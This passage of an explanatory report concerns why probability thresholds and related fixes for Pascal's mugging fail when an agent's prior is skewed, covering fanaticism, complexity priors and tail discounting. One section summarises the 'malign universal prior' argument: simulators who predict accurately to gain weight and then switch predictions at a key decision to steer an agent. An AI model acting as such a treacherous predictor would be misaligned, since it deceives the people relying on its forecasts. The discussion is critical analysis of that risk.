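# Why probability thresholds fail when the prior itself is skewed

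## Expected value, priors and the problem of tiny probabilities

In decision theory, the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to multiply the probability of each possible result by how good that result would be, add up the products, and pick the option with the largest total. The rule runs into trouble with very small probabilities of very large payoffs, because one far-fetched possibility can outweigh everything else the agent believes. Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed several repairs, including the probability threshold, which treats every probability below some fixed level as zero. These repairs assume that the agent's starting probabilities are roughly reasonable. If an agent instead starts out far too confident in one bad hypothesis, that hypothesis can govern the decision without having a low probability or an enormous payoff, so the repairs miss it.

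### Expected utility and Bayes' rule

The expected utility of an act is a weighted average. Take every outcome the act might have, multiply its utility (a number for how good the outcome is, or how strongly the agent prefers it) by its probability given the act, and add:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o), where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected value with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. The expected value of carrying it is therefore 5, and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should carry it.

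Some writers use expected value instead, where the numbers are proportional to the amount of good in an outcome, so saving two lives counts exactly twice as much as saving one. A utility function, by contrast, may level off as the amount of good increases, and one of the repairs below is to make it do so.

The probabilities have to come from somewhere. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees the evidence in question, and Bayes' rule fixes how the evidence should change them. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false:

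odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The following example uses figures from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003). About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive at the start of 2000 died that year, so the odds that a randomly chosen American died were about 1 to 114. Of those who died, 57% were at least 75, compared with under 6% of those who lived, so learning that the person was at least 75 gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of about 1 to 11, a probability of roughly 8%. If the prior odds had been even, the same evidence would have raised the probability of death above 90%.

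### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 blog post. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and says that if he doesn't get them, he will use magic powers from outside our simulated universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for repeated exponentiation. The number 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, or 7,625,597,484,987. The number 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the stranger's, is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it.

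The mugger is almost certainly lying, but that doesn't make the expected harm small. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible is long, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager, in which an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the better bet at any odds. A common reply is that we can imagine a god who punishes belief for every god who rewards it, so the infinities cancel. With finite numbers, the cancellation would have to be exact. Any small difference between the probability that paying saves the people and the probability that paying kills them is multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, and the result makes the five dollars negligible. A reader commenting on the post argued that such a difference exists because people keep their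 word somewhat more often than chance.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, rewrote the case as a dialogue without a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep such a promise at 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the contents, and Pascal sensibly replies that he finds the bigger promise much harder to believe. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal assigns a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion to the hypothesis that the man has them and will also deliver whatever he promises, however extravagant. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. At those odds, the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, a net gain of 99, so Pascal hands over the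 wallet.

If the mugger's target makes a mistake, it is committing to a probability before he hears the size of the promised payoff. When the mugger offered money, the target was protected because he lowered the probability as the promised sum grew. He could do the same for any payoff, lowering the probability at least as fast as the payoff grows, but one of the most principled ways of setting a prior doesn't work like that.

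### Why a complexity prior permits it

A complexity prior is a formal version of Occam's razor. If the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis is K bits long, the hypothesis gets a weight of about 2^−K, so each extra bit halves its weight. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of inductive inference is based on a prior of this kind.

The prior depends only on the length of the program, not on its running time or memory use. Nobody could write out 3↑↑↑3 in ordinary digits, because it has far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe, but a very short program can compute it. Moving to 3↑↑↑↑3 adds only one arrow. If that arrow took ten bits, the prior would fall by a factor of 1,024, while the payoff would rise by a factor too large to write down. The mugger's story about magic powers is long and therefore improbable, but that penalty applies only once, and raising the stakes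 further reduces the prior very little compared with the increase in the payoff.

The same point applies to the expected-utility sum. Suppose the nth hypothesis in a list has weight 2^−n. If its payoff is n, the terms shrink quickly and the sum is 2. If its payoff is 2^n, every term equals 1 and the sum grows without bound. If its payoff is a tower of n threes, the terms themselves soon grow extremely fast.

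The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that the same problem arises without a contrived list. He assumed an agent that gives some positive probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with its data, with probabilities that never drop below some positive computable function. He also assumed a utility function whose absolute value is at least that of some unbounded computable function. Under those conditions, infinitely many terms of the sum have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum does not converge.

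The proof numbers all programs and defines B(x) as the largest output that any program up to number x produces on a given input. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. The proof also assumes that the prior shrinks no faster than some computable function, so for infinitely many hypotheses the payoff multiplied by the probability is at least 1. Past observations can't rule out these hypotheses, because all of them agree with the data so far and differ only on the case the agent has yet to try.

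De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes. If the agent's utility has no upper or lower bound, then (on similar assumptions) every policy has an undefined expected utility, so the agent cannot rank its policies. The problem can therefore arise without a mugger. De Blanc mentions a few solutions, including a smaller set of hypotheses, and thinks the simplest may be a bounded utility function.

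### Three remedies

Each term in the sum is a probability times a utility, and the remedies differ in which of the two they alter.

A probability threshold changes the probability used to make a decision. Pascal may still believe that the mugger has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of delivering, but he treats that chance as zero when he calculates expected value.

Bounded utility changes the other factor, utility, by giving it a finite upper and lower limit. If no outcome can be worth more than a million happy days, the expected value of the mugger's offer is at most a ten-billionth of a happy day, so Pascal refuses it.

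A leverage penalty also changes the probability, but earlier, in the prior. It lowers the prior probability of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people the agent could affect if the hypothesis were true. The mugger therefore gains nothing by naming more victims, because the prior falls as fast as the stakes rise.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Philosophers dispute all three, even though they look like common sense when used against the mugger. The dispute would continue even if every prior were sound.

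*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2023), gives the sharpest statement of the problem. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives you 100 years with probability 0.999². Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket offers 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and you die that night.

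Every view about such choices has an implausible consequence. On a reckless view, every swap in the series is an improvement, so for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, some finite payoff would be better to have at that probability. On a timid view, at least one swap is not an improvement. Someone who holds ticket 400, say, would turn down ticket 401 even if the prize were a googol times as many years, because no finite increase in the payoff makes up for the slightly lower probability. On a non-transitive view, each swap is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first. This means giving up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

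If timidity is false, then for any sure payoff, some larger payoff at a slightly lower probability is better, and some still larger payoff at a slightly lower probability again is better than that. Finitely many such steps can make the probability arbitrarily low. If "better than" is transitive, the final long shot is better than the original sure payoff, so recklessness follows.

Maximizing expected value is reckless whenever value has no upper limit. A ceiling on utility makes an agent timid. A probability threshold does too, because no prize can compensate for a small drop in probability from just above the threshold to just below it. The leverage penalty instead changes the probabilities the agent starts with, but given those probabilities, the agent must still be reckless, timid or non-transitive.

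Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the problem with timidity using a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid agent might hold that a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives would be no better. If the raffle is changed so that 99% of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1% save 999, that looks like a clear improvement. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, the unlucky 1% of wins save nobody, and the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people. If each change is an improvement, this raffle is better than the original, which the timid agent denies. The argument is hard to resist, but it relies on transitivity over a thousand steps, and someone who distrusts long chains of small improvements may distrust this one too.

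### The case for fanaticism

Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, as the least bad option. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life for certain by buying bednets or fund research with perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of bringing about infinitely many blissful lives. Most people's intuition favours the bednets. Wilkinson distrusts this intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let the ranking of gambles depend on events nobody can now affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. If total value has a ceiling, for example, good lives already lived leave less room below it.

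In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Christian Tarsney argues that anti-fanaticism, the demand that small probabilities always carry limited weight, conflicts with three very plausible principles: that preferences don't run in circles, a minimal principle of dominance, and that any outcome could be better or worse. This is a narrower claim than that rationality requires fanaticism, which he doesn't defend. He also points out that most real long shots don't involve small probabilities. A voter, for example, raises her candidate's chances very slightly from one middling figure to another, rather than turning certain defeat into a slim chance of victory. Tarsney shows that in such cases, ceilings on utility and refined thresholds need not restrain an agent any more than expected value does. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), he concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes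 to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism.

Jacob Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that fanatics face many of the difficulties they raise for everyone else. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) proposes setting formal decision theory aside when the values get huge.

Nobody doubts that the mugger is almost certainly lying, and the three remedies rely on this. A threshold has no effect on a hypothesis unless its probability falls below the threshold. A ceiling on utility works against the mugger because a tiny probability times a finite ceiling is tiny. Under the same ceiling of a million happy days, though, a hypothesis with a probability of 30% can still contribute 300,000 happy days to the expected value. The leverage penalty makes the probability itself tiny, but only for a hypothesis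 that promises vast influence. All three remedies are designed for a hypothesis that has a tiny probability and sways the decision because its payoff is so large.

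## What it means for a prior to be skewed toward one hypothesis

An agent choosing between two acts only needs the difference between their expected utilities, and that difference can be split up by hypothesis. For each hypothesis, take the utility of act A if the hypothesis is true, subtract the utility of act B, and multiply by the hypothesis's weight, meaning the probability the agent gives it. Then add up the results:

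EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ P(h) × [U(A, h) − U(B, h)], where the sum runs over the hypotheses h.

A hypothesis affects a decision in proportion to its weight multiplied by the difference it makes to utility. In Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger's hypothesis has a tiny weight but determines the decision because it makes such a large difference to utility. A hypothesis with ordinary stakes can also determine the decision if the agent believes it firmly enough.

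### The stay-or-change example

Suppose an agent is considering whether to change its settled way of doing things. Staying yields a utility of 0.3 under either of two hypotheses. Changing yields 0.8 if the ordinary hypothesis is true, but 0 if the bad hypothesis is true, because then anyone who abandons the old way ends up with nothing.

| | Ordinary hypothesis true | Bad hypothesis true | Expected utility if the bad hypothesis has weight 0.001 | Expected utility if it has weight 0.7 |
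|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Change | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7992 | 0.24 |

If the bad hypothesis has weight w, changing is worth 0.8 × (1 − w). That is more than 0.3 as long as w is below 0.625. An agent who gives the bad hypothesis a weight of 0.001 therefore changes, while an agent who gives it 0.7 stays. They agree about how good each outcome would be, and neither makes a mistake in the arithmetic. The second agent's prior is skewed compared with the first's, which serves here as the reference prior. (Objective Bayesian statisticians use "reference prior" as a technical term. Here it only means the prior used for comparison.)

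The bad hypothesis could also change the first agent's choice, but only if the stakes were much higher. With a weight of 0.001, it would have to make changing about 500 worse than staying, instead of 0.3 worse, a difference 1,665 times as large. The agent would reach the same tipping point if the stakes stayed the same and the odds of the bad hypothesis were multiplied by 1,665.

### Fanaticism and missing hypotheses

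Fanaticism is a willingness to act on tiny probabilities of very large payoffs. The agent who stays doesn't need it, because it is acting on the hypothesis it considers most likely, and no outcome in the example is worth more than 0.8. Someone who firmly rejects fanaticism could have the same prior and make the same choice. Bostrom's Pascal, by contrast, is rightly almost certain that the mugger is lying but hands over the wallet anyway. To change their minds, we would argue with Pascal about what to do with tiny probabilities and with the staying agent about how likely the bad hypothesis is.

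A skewed prior also differs from a misspecified model, which leaves out the truth altogether. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there, but the staying agent gives the ordinary hypothesis a weight of 0.3, which evidence could raise. Sometimes an omission is hard to avoid even in principle. Solomonoff's theory of induction can be built by mixing every computable source of data, which covers an enormous range but gives no weight to a source that no computer could simulate. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that restricting ourselves to computable sources is still an assumption about the world, and one that is difficult to assess.

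An extremely skewed prior is in practice much like one that leaves a hypothesis out. An agent who gives the ordinary hypothesis a weight of 10^−50 has technically included it, but would need extremely strong evidence to take it seriously.

### Can a coherent prior be wrong?

Many Bayesians would object to calling any coherent prior skewed. On the subjectivist view, which Sterkenburg traces to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, rationality requires degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability and to change with evidence in the right way, but doesn't limit where they start. The staying agent's weights are 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1, so it has broken no rule.

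A mathematical argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1963) strengthens the objection. For any computable method that assigns probabilities to the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can write a program that generates a sequence the method predicts badly. At each step, the program runs the method and outputs a digit to which the method gave a probability of no more than one half. The method never settles on the right predictions, even though the sequence is computable. Every computable prior therefore does badly in some computable world, and no perfectly neutral prior exists from which to measure skew.

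The subjectivist is right that coherence alone can't settle whether a prior is skewed, so this report defines a skewed prior as one that gives a hypothesis much more weight than some stated standard supports. Someone who rejects the standard can deny that the prior is skewed. Calling a prior skewed also doesn't imply that the hypothesis is false. If the bad hypothesis is true, the agent with the skewed prior keeps its 0.3, and the agent with the reference prior loses everything.

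Calibration is the most familiar standard. If an agent gives a weight of 0.7 to many hypotheses, about 70% of them should be true. If only 1 in 1,000 are, the agent is badly overconfident. This standard works well for weather forecasts but poorly for a hypothesis about the basic nature of the world, because we can't observe many worlds and count how often the hypothesis is true. We would have to group it with others that seem similar, and the result would depend on which ones we chose. Statisticians also have tests for whether data conflict with a prior in a single case, but those tests need data that bear on the hypothesis.

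Under a symmetry rule, two hypotheses should get the same weight if nothing relevant distinguishes them, even without data on past cases. This is persuasive for the faces of a die, whose shape and material justify treating them alike. But for most hypotheses about the world, someone first has to decide what counts as one hypothesis, and the weights follow from that decision.

A critic can also check whether a prior depends on an arbitrary choice. Suppose that in setting its prior, the agent made a choice it admits it could have made differently, and that another choice would have given the bad hypothesis a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.7. Then the 0.7 reflects the choice, and the agent has no reason to trust it. This is the hardest of the three standards for a subjectivist to dismiss, because it relies on what the agent admits and not on the critic's prior. But it can only undermine a weight,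 not supply a better one, and the 0.001 may depend on the choice just as much as the 0.7 did.

### Even odds and the choice of partition

Pascal's wager contains an example. Ian Hacking's 1972 analysis, *The Logic of Pascal's Wager*, separates three arguments in Pascal's text. The best known works at any odds. In another, Pascal assigns God's existence a probability of one half because he holds that reason can't decide the question, which he compares to a coin toss.

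If the probability that God exists is one half, Pascal's wager doesn't depend on a tiny probability or an infinite reward. Pascal notes that if you were staking one life at even odds to win three, you would have to play. The expected return is 1.5 lives, more than the one staked. He then raises the reward to an infinity of happy life. Hacking saw little merit in the assumption of equal chances, and most later discussion has concentrated on the version without it.

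The one half comes from the partition, which is the way the possibilities are divided before each gets an equal share of the probability. "God exists" and "God does not exist" get one half each. The probability of the wager's God, who rewards belief, falls to one third without any new evidence if the possibilities are that God, a God who rewards honest doubt, and no God.

The stay-or-change example is just as sensitive to how the hypotheses are divided. With two hypotheses and equal shares, the bad hypothesis gets 0.5, changing is worth 0.4, and the agent changes. If the agent splits the bad hypothesis into two versions, one where ruin comes at once and one where it comes after a year, but doesn't split the ordinary hypothesis, the bad versions together get two thirds. Changing is then worth about 0.27, and the agent stays. Equal shares would also give the skewed prior's 0.7 with seven bad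 versions and three ordinary ones, and the reference prior's 0.001 with one bad version and 999 ordinary ones. Anyone defending either prior could therefore claim to be treating all the possibilities equally.

### The choice of description language

The choice of language can skew a complexity prior, even though the prior weights hypotheses by description length and nobody has to divide up the possibilities by hand. An idea that one programming language expresses with a single command may take pages in another. If a change of language makes a hypothesis just ten bits shorter, its weight rises 1,024-fold relative to hypotheses whose length stays the same.

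The reference prior in the stay-or-change example gives the bad hypothesis odds of 1 to 999. If a new language shortens the bad hypothesis's description by ten bits and leaves the ordinary hypothesis's description the same length, the bad hypothesis's weight rises from 0.001 to about 0.51. The agent still changes, but by a much smaller margin. If the description is eleven bits shorter, which is less than the length of two typed characters, the weight rises to about 0.67 and the agent stays.

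Defenders of complexity priors answer with the invariance theorem. A program in one universal language can translate programs from any other, and the translator has a fixed length, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions in the two languages never differ by more than a constant. Sterkenburg explains why this helps less than it seems to. For two fixed languages, the difference per symbol shrinks to zero as the data sequence grows. But if the sequence is fixed first, we can choose languages that make the difference as large as we like, and so too the ratio between the probabilities that the two priors give to the sequence. An agent that must decide today is in this second situation because its data are already fixed, and the constant could be a few bits or many thousands.

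Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad the choice of language can be by constructing harmful ones. One yields the dogmatic prior, which gives high weight to a world that punishes every departure from a fixed policy. The stay-or-change example is a miniature version of it. The language is fairly close to an ordinary one in at least one direction, since running ordinary programs in it takes only about −log₂ ε extra bits, where ε measures how poor the agent's prospects must be before it will consider leaving the policy. For an ε of 0.001, that is about ten bits.

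One obvious remedy is to allow only natural languages, meaning ones that aren't rigged. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of "natural." We could require a short translator to and from some standard language, but we would then have to choose the standard. The physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by ranking languages according to how easily they simulate one another. He looked for a stable set of weights over all of them and proved that none exists.

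### Christiano's argument about the universal prior

A prior could be skewed even if nobody rigs the language used to define it. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a universal complexity prior, which includes every possible program, may give great weight to worlds run by simulators who want to influence whoever is using the prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in more detail.

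1. A very short program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws and, since running time costs nothing, can keep going until intelligent life has evolved and spread.
2. Some of the inhabitants work out that their universe has a short description. They realize that programs which simulate it and read off some part of it as output have a noticeable weight in the universal priors of people in other universes.
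3. Some of them want to affect those other universes. They work out where people are using such a prior to make important decisions, and which parts of their own universe a short program would be most likely to read.
4. They write accurate predictions into those parts. The programs that read them fit the data, so they keep their weight while worse predictors lose theirs.
5. When an important decision arrives, the simulators switch to whatever prediction will produce the choice they want.

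In the stay-or-change example, the simulators would predict everything correctly for years and then, at the moment of decision, predict that changing leads to nothing.

The argument works only if the simulators' programs are at least competitive with a program that simulates our own universe and picks out the right observer. Picking out the observer takes many bits, because the program has to specify, say, one camera on one planet in a vast universe. The simulators can save many of those bits, because they only care about observers who are using this kind of prior to decide something important. Xu guesses that this applies to between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and to perhaps one decision in a thousand. Ignoring all the others narrows the simulators' options by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, which saves 30 to 40 bits.

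Xu estimates how many bytes it takes to describe the simulators' own universe by using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. He allows about 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life, and 2 for the instruction that reads the output. He then widens the total of 16 bytes to a range of 10 to 1,000. By comparison, he thinks the observations of anyone using the prior for an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information.

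Some objections have fairly good answers. A program that predicts well and then turns malicious need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because nobody has to write the betrayal into the program. It follows from the goals of beings who evolved inside the simulation. Another objection is that simulators with opposite aims should cancel out, much as the god who punishes belief cancels the god who rewards it. Xu replies that weights fall so steeply with program length that a single simple universe could outweigh all its rivals for a given decision.

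It is harder to explain how the simulators could know which part of their universe the program reads. The instructions that produce the output have no effect on anything inside the simulation, so the inhabitants never see them. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* imagines a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could take one of three forms. Even inhabitants who understood the rest of the machine perfectly would face 3^80 equally likely possibilities. In the comments, Christiano answers that they can write the same message in many places at once, in the highest-energy events in their universe or in clumps of matter the size of stars, and ignore the places they can't control, so they don't need to find the right one. A program that reads a random camera on Earth has to single out something far more obscure than any of those. This comparison between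 the two kinds of program seems right, but it doesn't establish how much weight either has.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, raises a different objection, that the simulators can't both influence a prior and predict how anyone would use it. They can influence the universal prior, but no computer can calculate it exactly, so the simulators, who live inside a computer program, can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could study people who use a practical approximation, but that would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe is extremely slow, so the simulators couldn't influence the approximation. A commenter replied that influence doesn't require a full simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will weigh the advice without building a copy of the government.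 Nostalgebraist doubted that the comparison with an ideal predictor would hold if there were even small errors, since the simulators would be reasoning about a system that contains them.

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, first suspected that the universal prior was not mistaken. If it gives great weight to our being in a simulation, perhaps we should too, and by that standard it isn't skewed. He came to think that it is mistaken, because it doesn't assume that the predictor is part of the world. Under this prior, a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor on an inhabited planet and not from, say, the inside of a star. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is inside it, so we wouldn't penalize a hypothesis for those bits. The simulation hypothesis avoids much of the penalty, because simulators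 have no interest in the insides of stars.

Wyeth thinks the answer depends mainly on whether the physics of the simulators' universe takes more bits to describe than the observer's location in ours, and he can't tell whether it does. For the prior to be malign, he adds, the simulators' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes and have enormous computing power to spare. The hypothesis that they will intervene also loses weight each time an important moment passes and nothing happens. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

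That seems a reasonable guess, but little more. Xu's range for the simulators' universe spans almost 8,000 bits, and eleven bits are enough to reverse the stay-or-change decision. The argument gives a reason to worry that a prior built only on simplicity could have a large and unwelcome skew, but it doesn't show that such a prior has one.

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi (2024) thinks the complexity prior is a distraction. He imagines people asking an oracle, a machine built only to make accurate predictions, whether their president will later approve of going to war with an alien civilization. The oracle reasons that simulated oracles facing such questions probably outnumber real ones, and that the simulators probably favour the aliens. It therefore predicts that the president will regret the war, although by any normal calculation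 the humans would win.

According to Matolcsi, the people went wrong by asking for a probability. Their decision matters far more if they are in the real universe, where large parts of space depend on it, than if they are in a simulation that takes few resources to run and may soon be switched off. An agent that multiplied each hypothesis's weight by the difference its decision makes under that hypothesis could think it was probably in a simulation and still act almost as if it weren't. This answer only works if the decision makes little difference under the bad hypothesis. In the stay-or-change example, the difference is 0.3 under the bad hypothesis and 0.5 under the ordinary one, so a weight of 0.7 on the bad hypothesis is enough to keep the agent where it is.

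## Rules that ignore small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. He was trying to solve his own puzzle, which philosophers now call the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected payoff (half of $2, a quarter of $4), so the total is infinite, yet three players in four win $4 or less. A player who ignores every game longer than 50 tosses calculates an expected payoff of $50.

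Bradley Monton revived the proposal in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and named it Nicolausian discounting. He argues that because we only live once, we have good reason to avoid choices that will very probably make our lives go badly, even if their expected utility is high. Nicholas Smith had defended a weaker view in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), on which a rational agent may ignore small probabilities but doesn't have to. Smith argues that any rule for a practical activity has to tolerate some error, much as a building plan might allow a board to be 2 mm too wide.

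*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) lists several proposed thresholds below which a probability can be ignored. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the probability that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton derives a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion from the $50 he would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, which makes Buffon's threshold about 200 billion times as high as his.

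The proposals also differ on what the agent should ignore, and the simplest ones fail for reasons unrelated to skewed priors.

### Ignoring improbable outcomes

In the simplest version, the agent discards every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1, and then maximizes expected utility.

The result depends on how finely the agent divides the outcomes. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that picks a whole number at random from −1 up to some large N and pays that many dollars. The game is worth playing, since the most the agent can lose is a dollar. But if N is large enough, every number has a probability below the threshold, so the agent ignores every outcome. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives another example. If a drive to the shops carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident, the chance in any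 particular inch of the drive is far smaller, and an agent who considers the inches one by one will see no reason to wear a seatbelt.

Grouping outcomes of equal utility solves the seatbelt problem, but not Pruss's game, where every number pays a different amount. The agent could lower the threshold until some outcome passes, but this fails if the payoff can take any value in a continuous range, because each exact value then has a probability of zero.

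This version can also make an agent prefer an option that can't turn out better than the alternative and might turn out worse. Kosonen describes two prospects that depend on a random number from 1 to 100. Prospect A pays $10 for the numbers 1 to 50, $100 for 51 and nothing for the rest. Prospect B is identical except that it pays $100 instead of $10 for the number 50, so B is better. With a threshold of 3%, which is far too high but keeps the arithmetic simple, the agent ignores the $100 prize in both prospects. After rescaling, the chance of $10 is 0.5/0.99 in A and 0.49/0.98 in B, so A is worth about $5.05 and B exactly $5. The agent therefore chooses A. Using the improbable outcomes as a tiebreaker doesn't help, because the agent doesn't value the two prospects equally.

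### Ignoring improbable states

The agent could instead ignore the same improbable states of the world for every option. In Kosonen's example, it would ignore the numbers 50 and 51 in both prospects, find that the prospects tie, and then use the ignored states to choose B.

Someone still has to decide what counts as one state. Kosonen considers an agent that compares two options at a time and groups numbers into one state when the differences between them don't affect that comparison. Again a random number from 1 to 100 decides the payoffs, but the threshold is now 2%. Prospect A pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise. Prospect B always pays $10. Prospect C pays $1,000 if the number is 1 and $1 otherwise.

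When the agent compares A and B, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2%, just high enough to count, so it prefers A, which has an expected payoff of $20. When it compares B and C, the number 1 forms its own state with a probability of 1%. The agent ignores that state and prefers B's $10 to C's $1. When it compares C and A, the numbers 1 and 2 give different results, so they form separate states of 1% each. The agent ignores both and prefers C's $1 to nothing. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

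Comparing all three options at once removes the cycle. The numbers 1 and 2 then count as separate states, so the agent ignores both and chooses B. But if C is no longer available, the agent switches from B to A, even though it would not have chosen C.

### Tail discounting

Beckstead and Thomas formulate a version that avoids these problems, though they don't endorse it. The agent orders an option's possible payoffs from worst to best. A payoff is in the left tail if the probability of getting that payoff or a worse one is below the threshold, and in the right tail if the probability of getting that payoff or a better one is below it. The agent compares options by their expected value given that the payoff is in neither tail, and uses the tails only to break ties.

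Kosonen's more exact formulation handles payoffs that fall only partly within a tail. If the threshold is ε, the agent trims exactly ε of probability from each end and divides the remaining probabilities by 1 − 2ε. In Pruss's game, this removes a little probability from the smallest and largest payoffs and leaves a game well worth playing. With a threshold of 3%, the prospects that pay $10 or $100 both come to about $5.11, and the tiebreaker correctly favours B. Kosonen also describes a similar rule, stochastic discounting, which keeps the probability of an extreme gain but values it only as much as the largest gain that the agent has a non-negligible chance of equalling or beating.

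Tail discounting can still reverse an agent's preferences in strange ways. Most of us would prefer getting nothing to a coin toss that either wins $1 or loses $1,000,000, and an agent that discounts tails agrees. But its preference changes if each option is mixed with $1, so that the agent has a 98% chance of getting $1 and a 2% chance of facing the original option. The first mixture gives $1 with a probability of 98% and otherwise nothing. The second gives $1 with a probability of 99% and loses $1,000,000 with a probability of 1%. With a threshold of 1%, the agent ignores the loss entirely and prefers the second mixture, however large the loss is. Kosonen shows that a trader could exploit this reversal by offering the agent a series of trades that leaves it worse off whatever happens.

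Some gambles consist entirely of improbable outcomes, none of which should be ignored, so anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a procedure for telling these gambles from the problematic ones. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure, including tail discounting, either gives fanatical verdicts as bad as those of ordinary expected utility theory or makes the agent's preferences cyclic. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't avoid the dilemma.

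Tail discounting is still the strongest of the three rules. It gives sensible answers in simple cases where the other two fail, and its faults are harder to find. If it can't handle a skewed prior, the cruder rules are unlikely to do better.

### A weight of 0.7

In the stay-or-change example, the agent with the skewed prior stays. It gives the bad hypothesis a weight of 0.7, so changing is worth 0.24 and staying is worth 0.3.

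Changing leads to 0.8 with a probability of 0.3 and to 0 with a probability of 0.7. The two states have the same probabilities as these outcomes, and none is low enough to ignore, so ignoring improbable outcomes or states makes no difference. Tail discounting slightly lowers the value an agent assigns to changing. With a threshold of 1%, the agent trims 0.01 from each end and values changing at 0.8 × 0.29/0.98, or about 0.237, rather than 0.24. The value falls because trimming equal amounts from both ends takes a larger share of the less probable outcome, which here is the good one.

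A higher threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold high enough to exclude the bad hypothesis (above 0.7) would also exclude the ordinary one, which has a weight of only 0.3. Monton's reason for the rule also supports the wrong choice here. Given this prior, an agent that wants to avoid choices that will probably turn out badly has an extra reason to stay.

### How much error a threshold can absorb

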